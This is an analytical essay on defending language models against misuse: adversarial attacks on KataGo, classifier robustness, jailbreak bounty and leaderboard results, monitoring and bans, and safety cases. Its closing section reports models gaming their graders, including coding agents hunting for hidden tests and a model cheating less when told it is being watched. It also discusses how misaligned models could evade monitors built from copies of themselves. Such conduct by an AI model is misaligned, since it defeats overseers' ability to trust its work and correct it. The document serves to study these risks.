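Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much of this training, and two other defences. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. They trained new adversaries against every defence. Win rates depend heavily on how far the defending program searches, so the table gives both.

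| Defending program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the other exploits were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that these variations look much alike to a human, who would find them about equally easy to defend against, but the defending programs did not generalise well from one to the next.

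The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The adversary that beat it 81% of the time at 512 positions per move won 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 42% of games at the highest setting needed 26% as much computing power as the defender had used in total. Wang and colleagues had already thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo take too much computing power to exploit.

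In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A better grader would have saved almost none of that computing power, since scoring a game of Go takes almost no computation. Even the perfect harmlessness grader in the thought experiment gives only limited help with finding attacks.

Later work has made some progress with a mixed design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on human games. In tests on 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary won 24% of games against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and earlier defences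 had failed that test. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how today's version would do.

Some differences between Go and chatbot misuse make Go harder to defend. The adversary could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo without limit, whereas a chatbot company may notice thousands of strange requests and close the account. KataGo also has to play on in any position, while a chatbot can decline an odd request. Other differences make Go easier to defend. The adversary can make only legal moves, and KataGo has a single goal, so its training involves no conflict between following instructions and refusing. I expect language models to lack robustness too, but the win rates in Go don't measure how often a jailbreak works.

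### Text classifiers with known labels

The closest comparison for language models comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that also took part in the Go work. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether an email is spam, a film review is positive, or two passwords match. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

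Automated attacks then added a short string of text that left the correct answer unchanged. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand and got it wrong afterwards. Making a model fail on a question it had just answered correctly is close to what a jailbreak does.

The labels were more reliable on some tasks than others. In the password task and another that compared the lengths of two words, the examples were constructed so that the right answer was certain. Two harder tasks, on helpfulness and harmlessness, used human preferences between replies as labels, and even without an attack the smallest and largest models got only about 59% to 71% of these right. The spam, film and constructed tasks are therefore better evidence about failures where the right answer is known.

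Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no apparent difference. Size helped the Qwen models on some tasks but not others. In a separate test, Qwen models got steadily better at refusing harmful requests as they got larger, but they had already gone through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the improvement.

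Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to become equally robust.

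Part of this robustness carried over to attacks the models had not been trained on. When the added text appeared slightly earlier in the input, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones kept less. When it appeared at the very beginning, no model resisted it reliably. The models had not learned to ignore the text in every position, even though the correct answer was the same in all three and the labels were no harder to obtain.

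The study also compared how attack and defence improve with more computing power. Let D be what the defender spends on adversarial training and A what the attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time. Over the range the researchers tested, the relationship was roughly

A ∝ D^s, with s less than 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If both sides double their compute, the attacker's success rate goes up. This held for every model size in the comparison, but larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. However, this conclusion extrapolates from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

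There are other reasons not to apply these curves directly to misuse. The strongest attack needed access to the model's internals and tuned its text separately for every example, so it doesn't show how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak. The only defence was adversarial training, whereas developers usually combine several measures. But many developers screen requests and replies with classifiers, so the failures are directly relevant to the cheap copy of a perfect grader described earlier.

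### Questions that a model flags and then answers

In the Go and classification experiments, the correct answer came from outside the system, but in a third case the model itself could supply it. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised as jailbreaks. They first asked general-purpose models to label each prompt as harmful or harmless, and compared these models with commercial and open-source screening products.

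The general-purpose models mostly did better than the specialised products. GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful prompts, whether plain or disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, a specialised product, recognised many jailbreaks but caught no more than about 3% of the plain harmful questions in any category. Some products flagged anything phrased like a jailbreak. The accompanying post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, gives the example of a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

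These are the kind of grading errors that the reduction concerns, and GPT-4, a more capable judge, avoided many of them. However, GPT-4 had a small advantage because it had also drafted the labels. Human reviewers then checked the labels on the borderline and harmful prompts.

Mariaccia and colleagues then compared each model's labels with how it responded to the same prompts as ordinary requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok 2 on more than half. The abstract presents the figures for Claude and Mistral as rates of answering questions that the models had correctly identified as harmful. But the chart behind them also includes prompts that a model called harmless and then refused. Claude's rate of answering prompts it had flagged as harmful could therefore be well below 30%.

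Answering a question after labelling it harmful is not always a failure, either. The prompts in this comparison came from all three levels of harm, and a model might label a borderline question harmful and then answer it carefully. A commenter on the post also pointed out that general-purpose models tend to be overcautious when asked to look for harm. The numbers are therefore a rough measure, but the finding is still plausible because refusing and labelling are separate tasks, and training on one may not fully carry over to the other.

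The results are also old. The main comparison used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large in January and February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added only for the consistency test. Developers have released several generations of models since then. Mariaccia and colleagues call the results a snapshot, and the rates should not be read as estimates for current models. The tests also covered only single messages, not conversations.

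This case is less of a problem for the reduction than Go is. If a model can already recognise a harmful request, the developer can have that model or a second one check requests first and block the harmful ones. In a small trial reported in the post, three models voting on 100 prompts caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model.

A commenter objected that having a model check itself roughly doubles the cost of running it, and that users would notice even a 1% rate of wrongly blocked requests. Someone replied with a suggestion to use a smaller model as the monitor, and guessed that this would add about 10% to the cost, but nobody had tested it on the benchmark. An attacker would also look for prompts that fool the monitor.

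### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

Go and password matching are unusual in having answers that everyone accepts. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that robustness research on language models suffers because it usually lacks such answers. They define the robustness of a model f on an input x by the worst change that an attacker can cause:

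largest value of d(f(x), f(x′)) over all altered inputs x′ that the attacker may use

Here d measures how far apart two outputs are. For an image classifier, d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it stays the same. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies, and no simple formula determines whether a reply has become harmful. Some replies are also hard to classify, such as one that agrees to help with a dangerous project but gives useless instructions. Developers also have different rules, so a test may count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a successful attack on a model whose developer never tried to prevent it.

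Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly better than random guessing, and warn that updating a commercial judge can drastically change the results. Some of the language model research above has the same weakness. Howe and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge replies in their refusal test, and the low accuracy on their harmlessness task may partly reflect people's disagreement about which reply is better.

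Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against one defence and 20% against another, and a judge correctly classifies 60% of successful attacks and 60% of failed ones. The measured success rates will be 42% and 44%. Researchers would need several thousand test replies for each defence to distinguish the two from chance variation, compared with about a hundred if the judge were perfect. If the judge erred more often on one defence's style of reply, they could rank the defences in the wrong order.

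The reduction of misuse to oversight is partly supported by the fact that scalable oversight would help people study jailbreaks as well as label training data. With better judges, researchers could tell which attacks work and which defences are worth developing. This benefit should grow as models become more capable. If a jailbroken model produces a long technical plan that no human in the laboratory can evaluate, researchers cannot tell whether the jailbreak succeeded.

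Schwinn and colleagues instead propose more research on narrow tasks that need no judge, such as getting a model to reveal a key that its developers trained it to withhold. They assume that current automated attacks are weak mainly because of their search algorithms, and that researchers can improve these algorithms largely without settling what counts as harm. Weak attacks make models look more robust than they are, and a better judge would not correct that.

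Simplified tasks may miss real attacks. People, rather than automated searches, found some simple rewordings that defeated most leading models. Defenders of language models can also use a second system to read a request or reply and assess its meaning, an option that image classification doesn't offer. This defence depends on how well the second system judges, which again favours the view that solving oversight would also solve misuse.

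Clear measurement has not been enough to prevent failures in image classification or Go. I think better graders would probably speed up work on jailbreaks but not replace it.

They would also leave some of the ambiguity unresolved. A very capable grader could determine whether a chemical procedure would work or a contract would cheat one of the parties, but it could not settle whether a model should reproduce a copyrighted song, because people who fully understand the reply may still disagree. The developer has to choose a rule before anyone can measure how well the model follows it under attack.

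## Classifiers, account bans and restricted access against hostile users

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic defends against jailbreaks by turning written rules about what counts as harm into two classifiers, one that reads requests and one that reads replies. On subjects such as chemical weapons, the classifiers block whatever they score as dangerous. They do the same job as the perfect grader that served as a release gate in the thought experiment, but they are trained models that are inexpensive to run and can make mistakes.

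### How written rules become a filter

The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list restricted and permitted topics in plain English. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals and producing them on a larger scale. The permitted list includes naming common medications and explaining school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential because it keeps the classifiers from refusing too many harmless requests.

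Anthropic builds the classifiers in five steps.

1. A model without refusal training writes requests on each topic, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
3. A model produces further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The developers add harmless text from contractors, which represents ordinary use.
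5. They train two language models on this collection, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier.

Developers can label a reply by what they asked for, without judging the reply itself. If they asked for text on a restricted topic, they can count the result as harmful. This weakens the reduction a little, because developers can sometimes get labels without having to recognise harmful text. In principle, they could ask a capable model for contracts with hidden traps and get training examples that no lawyer could have labelled. But the collection would contain only the kinds of trap that the model produces on request. A better grader would still help to find other kinds and to check that the examples labelled harmful really are.

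In use, the input classifier can block a request before the model answers. The output classifier runs while the model is writing. After each token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. To train this classifier, Sharma and colleagues minimise

λ · L + the sum of BCE(y, p_t) over every position t in the text

Here L is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. The label y is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after the first t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises the estimate more the further it is from the label, so the classifier does best if it recognises a harmful reply early. Because the system cannot undo a decision to stop, p_t gradually changes during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so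 far.

### What attackers achieved against the first version

The prototype classifiers that Anthropic tested most heavily were too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind these classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find a single jailbreak that produced answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

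One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but a programming error elsewhere in the system let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

The graders that scored the attacks counted how many expected facts a reply contained, so a long reply could score points without being very useful. Sharma and colleagues think that the highest-scoring participants mostly exploited this, and that many of the replies they got would have helped a criminal much less than the scores suggest.

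The researchers also used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, but refusal training still contributed surprisingly little.

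Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, many more harmless examples and new thresholds. Against automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute. The bounty participants never attacked this version, although the abstract gives its refusal and compute figures shortly after the result of the bounty programme.

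People attacked a system of this kind in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four participants had done so by the end of the week, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal.

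The participants had two advantages that a real criminal would lack, even against equally accurate classifiers. They could see from an automatic grader whether each reply was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its real service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

### The 2026 successor

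Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by having people attack the earlier design again. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four worked on all eight. Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, which was one weakness because a reply can look harmless without the request.

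The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the reply together with the request, as the perfect grader G(x, y) does. This safeguard used more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a simple probe of the guarded model's internal activity. The model already computes that activity to write its reply, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

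| System | Attempts by red teams | High-risk vulnerabilities | Worked on all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

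Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The company's red teams spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing it without finding a universal jailbreak.

The savings are much better established than the gain in robustness. If the final version were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would still yield at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. Its result is also consistent with it being no better than the two-stage system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with leading developers, Davies reported that the team had broken every frontier model it tested, but that this had become much harder.

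Some of the successor's improvement comes from better grading. Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers were more robust when trained on the same data. The switch to a single classifier gave the grader more information and also meant that a larger model checked replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The probe also helps because its errors and the second-stage classifier's overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers. An attacker therefore has to defeat two defences that fail on somewhat different inputs, and combining them worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers. Their errors are still correlated, but they are closer to the independence that made a second layer so effective in the thought experiment.

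### What it costs to break each company's model

Anthropic's tests cover only its own models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the organisation behind the text-classifier experiments, compared four companies' models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

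They tested the jailbreaks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they tried every jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

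| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok in the cyber domain alone at $24. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in only one of the five domains, biology, where the expert found no universal jailbreaks after finding ten in the older model.

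The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. The figures for Claude and GPT are statistical lower limits, because no jailbreak succeeded against those models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective kind against strong defences. They checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work.

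Three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, classified the attacks as successes or failures. In a sample of 600 replies that people had also labelled, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, but errors of this size are unlikely to change the ranking, because one side had hundreds of successes and the other had none.

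FAR.AI asked the models themselves whether the chemical and explosives requests, on which its outside experts had disagreed most, were harmful. Every model classed almost all of them as harmful and refused them when they came without a jailbreak. Grok and Gemini still helped when a jailbreak disguised the requests, so a lack of graders that recognise harm does not explain the gap between the companies. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences and says that other developers could copy publicly described methods.

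FAR.AI turned this into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends meeting it with filters on requests and replies, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity, training that gives the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and tests on combinations of attacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but if it fails, the developer has left out protections that competitors already use, which could matter to a government choosing a supplier.

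An attacker who fails with Claude can try Grok, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only if models with weaker safeguards are less capable of helping. Attackers can also run a downloaded model on their own computers, where no company's classifiers or account rules apply. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to collect samples of what a harmful answer would contain, though they didn't verify that the answers were accurate.

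### Catching the attacker without a robust model

In 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued that AI developers and funders should put more effort into adversarial robustness, because AI might soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks and models with refusal training could still be jailbroken. A decade of research on other kinds of AI had found no easy solution, but he thought progress was possible if researchers studied realistic attackers, and realistic defenders who can watch for suspicious activity and block users. His argument assumed that the most dangerous models would be closed, since robustness doesn't help once an attacker can retrain the model.

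Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, grew out of a reply to O'Gara. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree that robust models would make misuse easier to prevent. But they think a company could manage catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than the then-current GPT-4 and Claude 2, because it can also act against users.

Their main example is a small group without top experts that wants to build a biological weapon. They assume the group needs many hours of advice and so must ask at least hundreds of questions. The company removes the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model at perhaps five times the price. Customers have to show a passport or similar document. Several different monitoring models look for suspicious conversations, and human experts read the worst ones. The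 company permanently bans anyone caught and reports suspected terrorists to the FBI.

The monitors can miss most dangerous questions and still work. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and each question has a 5% chance of leading to discovery. The chance that the company catches the attacker before the last answer is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Repetition helps someone who is searching for a jailbreak, but here it helps the defender, because one detection is enough.

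Greenblatt and Shlegeris put the chance that at least one of 200 attackers gets all 100 answers at about 70%. They propose that the company shut the service down or greatly strengthen its checks once the FBI has more than three open investigations. If attackers come one after another, the chance that one succeeds before the company catches four is about 2%. The policy would work less well if many attacked at once or if human review took weeks.

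The result depends heavily on how many questions the attacker needs to ask. If ten good answers were enough, the company would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that one to thirty answers would help an attacker much, but they accept that this may be a crux. More capable models seem likely to make the problem worse, because one answer can contain more of the work.

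The calculation also assumes that the risk of being caught on one question is independent of the risk on the others. An attacker with a method that reliably fools every monitor could ask all 100 questions without being caught. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope that the company will ban attackers before they can find such a method by trial and error. But attackers can practise on openly available models first. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would let the company's red teams do the same, and would approve the system only if several teams would very probably be caught before getting through about 50 dangerous questions.

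In the discussion that followed, one reply objected that the plan still relies on automated monitors, which attackers can fool, and estimated the cost of using human reviewers instead. If a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and a reviewer paid $5 an hour needs 15 seconds for each, reading them all would cost $6.25 of a $20 monthly subscription. A monitor that could safely dismiss 99% of messages would reduce this to about six cents. Under this plan, a better monitor would mainly reduce the cost of human review and the number of innocent customers whose conversations strangers read.

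Human reviewers may eventually need help as well. An expert can probably recognise somebody trying to make a pathogen more dangerous without following every technical detail. But if the monitors flag a plan that no expert understands, the company will need something like scalable oversight to decide whether to close the account. The company can still ban people for obvious jailbreak attempts, whatever the model replied.

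For cybercrime, Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect a company to tolerate far more failures. Criminals can already hire hackers, so they think a model adds to the damage mainly by making hacking cheaper. Stopping criminals from sending more than 100,000 requests might be enough to keep the total damage under $100 million. That estimate depends on the model not being far better than human hackers, an assumption that looks weaker for models released in 2026.

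### The same measures against a misaligned model

Identity checks, prices and prosecution work because the attacker is a person, who has a limited number of passports, pays for every attempt and may be deterred by the threat of prison. They do almost nothing against a misaligned model, which can give sabotaged code to a customer with a perfect record. Higher prices don't prevent this, because the customer pays them.

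Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data helps against both misuse and misalignment. A model that never learned virology can't teach it to a terrorist or use it for a purpose of its own. This protection weakens as models get better at inferring missing facts from what they were trained on, and developers can't use it for skills that customers pay for, such as programming.

Monitoring and human review also work against misaligned models, and in one respect they work better than against hostile users. When reviewers catch a model deliberately planting security holes, they learn something about every copy with the same weights, whereas catching a customer tells them only about that customer. With a 5% chance of detection each time, the model would probably be caught within about fourteen attempts.

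But the assumption of separate risks is harder to defend when the adversary is a model. Copies of one model may all hide their harmful work in the same way, so a monitor that misses one attempt may miss them all. A monitor built from the same model might even let the attempts pass on purpose. The probe in Anthropic's newest classifiers has a related weakness. It relies on the guarded model's internal activity, which a user sending text has little control over but which a misaligned model produces itself.

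Human review is also harder when the model is the adversary. A terrorist has to tell the model roughly what he wants, which often gives him away. A model with a hidden aim doesn't have to tell anyone about it, so the reviewer may have only the finished work to judge. Redwood Research expects the solutions for misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate in practice. However, Greenblatt thinks that work on monitoring and bans also transfers well to AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they may be misaligned.

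### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A company that uses classifiers, monitoring and bans still has to decide whether together they are good enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a sample safety case to guide this decision with Redwood Research and others. In AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the company first has red teams attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a criminal would need to get past them. If testing all the safeguards at once is impractical, the company tests them separately and combines the results.

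The company then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would deter real attackers. This step also requires evidence about what the AI system can do and who might misuse it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose 200 people a year want to use a model for a certain kind of attack, and 1% of them would succeed with its full help. Without safeguards, two attacks a year would succeed. Red teams need about 30 hours to bypass the safeguards, and analysts believe that only one in twenty of the would-be attackers would keep trying for that long. With safeguards, the estimate therefore falls to one successful attack every ten years. If somebody then publishes a working jailbreak, bypassing the safeguards takes only a few minutes, and the estimate goes back up to nearly two a year.

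For this reason, AISI has the company keep testing after release, for instance by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk rises too far, the company has to improve the safeguards or change how it offers the model.

Sharma and colleagues made a rougher calculation of the same kind from their bounty programme. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project, because the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can look for missing information elsewhere.

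The numbers about attackers are probably the weakest part of such a safety case. Red teams can record how many hours a jailbreak takes, but hardly anyone knows how many terrorists would give up after ten hours. The number of hours is also only as reliable as the judge who decides when a red team has succeeded. If the judge misses dangerous answers, the safeguards look stronger than they are. Scalable oversight could help the judge catch those answers, which would make the safety case more accurate even if it didn't improve the safeguards.

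A company cannot reuse the uplift model to argue that its system is aligned. The model estimates how many would-be attackers will give up, based on how patience varies across a large group of people, and a misaligned system is not such a group.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic offered the same model with different safeguards to different customers. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* explains that Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, was the public version. Trusted organisations had private access to Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards. The successor also has two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

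On June 12, the US Commerce Department suspended access to both models, according to the security company F5 (2026). Researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it had to shut everyone out. Anthropic objected that every released model is open to narrow jailbreaks of this kind.

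The government lifted the order on June 30. When Fable 5 returned the next day, it had a new classifier that looks for requests to find or exploit vulnerabilities and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Redwood Research had similarly suggested that a company send moderately suspicious requests to a model too weak to be dangerous. According to F5, Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of tests but also catches some legitimate programming requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so the model's good result in the cyber domain applies to Fable 5 with this classifier in place.

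The US government also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model's release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Anthropic's two versions support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety from misuse is not a property of the model alone. A company that has vetted a customer knows something that no grader could learn from the request and the reply. The company can change the risk of misuse considerably, without changing the model's weights, by changing who may use the model and through which filters.

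Vetting has drawbacks that the companies' tests do not measure. Independent researchers and small firms also have software to defend, but they may find it harder than large organisations to qualify as trusted. A criminal could steal a trusted customer's password or get a job with one. The June suspension also shows how little a company may know about its ordinary users, since Anthropic could not sort them even by nationality.

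If Mythos were misaligned, a trusted organisation would get the same misaligned model as everyone else, with fewer filters between it and the organisation's systems. Vetting would reduce the danger only if trusted organisations also supervised the model more closely than the public does.

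## Models that exploit the graders that train them

A misaligned model may first exploit its own grader, and it can do so without intending to mislead anyone. Recent research on language models mostly calls this kind of specification gaming "reward hacking". The reward is the grade a model receives in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it tries different outputs and learns from their scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is now more than a collection of local bugs, because today's models work on open-ended tasks and can reason about how they will be evaluated.

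### How selection favours a grader's mistakes

Suppose that

grade = true quality + error

where quality and error are independent random numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (standard normal). The model produces 1,000 outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade.

The grades have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.24 on average, so the winning grade averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, about 2.3. The grader is unbiased, so its errors roughly cancel out over all 1,000 outputs, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a positive error makes an output more likely to win.

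The winner is still much better than a typical output, so selecting on an imperfect grade can be worthwhile. If the errors were half as large, they would make up only a fifth of the winner's grade.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one output in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its grade. The highest-graded of 100 outputs then has an average true quality of about 1.6, but the highest-graded of 1,000 has only about 1.0, despite a higher average grade. The larger search usually finds the bug, and the outputs that trigger it are otherwise ordinary.

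Reinforcement learning is more gradual than picking the single highest-scoring output, but it also favours outputs that the grader overrates, and it does so over many rounds. A hostile user who tries 1,000 prompts is also selecting for a safeguard's mistakes, but training changes the model itself, making it more likely to exploit the same mistakes again.

### Models that know the grader is wrong

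A model could work out that reviewers never compare the definitions with the annexes, and put the contract trap there for that reason, rather than finding the trap by trial and error. The contract and the grade might be the same in both cases.

Correcting the grades should discourage a habit that a model picked up by accident. But a model that understands the grader's weakness can exploit errors that never came up in training, and it can behave well whenever it expects a better check. Correcting its grades may only teach it to hide deliberate flaws where the grader will still miss them.

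It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is cheating deliberately or repeating a shortcut it learned in training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find them. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the stored version-control files, and then searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui considers this a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers, although it looks like deliberate cheating. If so, the habit persisted even where the leak was gone, and repairing a grader late in training may not undo what the model has already learned from it.

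A small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points more towards awareness of the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The writer calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single environment.

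### Why helper models are a weak point

Most plans for aligning a powerful model rely on helper models to train or check it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argued that such plans fail if the main model exploits its helpers. It expected the helpers to have exploitable weaknesses, as every other machine learning system had.

The risk depends on the main model's ability to exploit the helper and on its incentive to do so. Its ability depends on how much computing power it can use and how much information it has about the helper. Its incentive is strongest when the helper's output is the grade that training maximises. FAR.AI rated five approaches on this basis and described the ratings as subjective.

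| Approach | What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | A reward model, trained on people's judgments, grades outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | AI systems help a judge to grade outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Supplies examples for the main model to copy | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
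| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | A model that imitates people consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing | Tests or inspects the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

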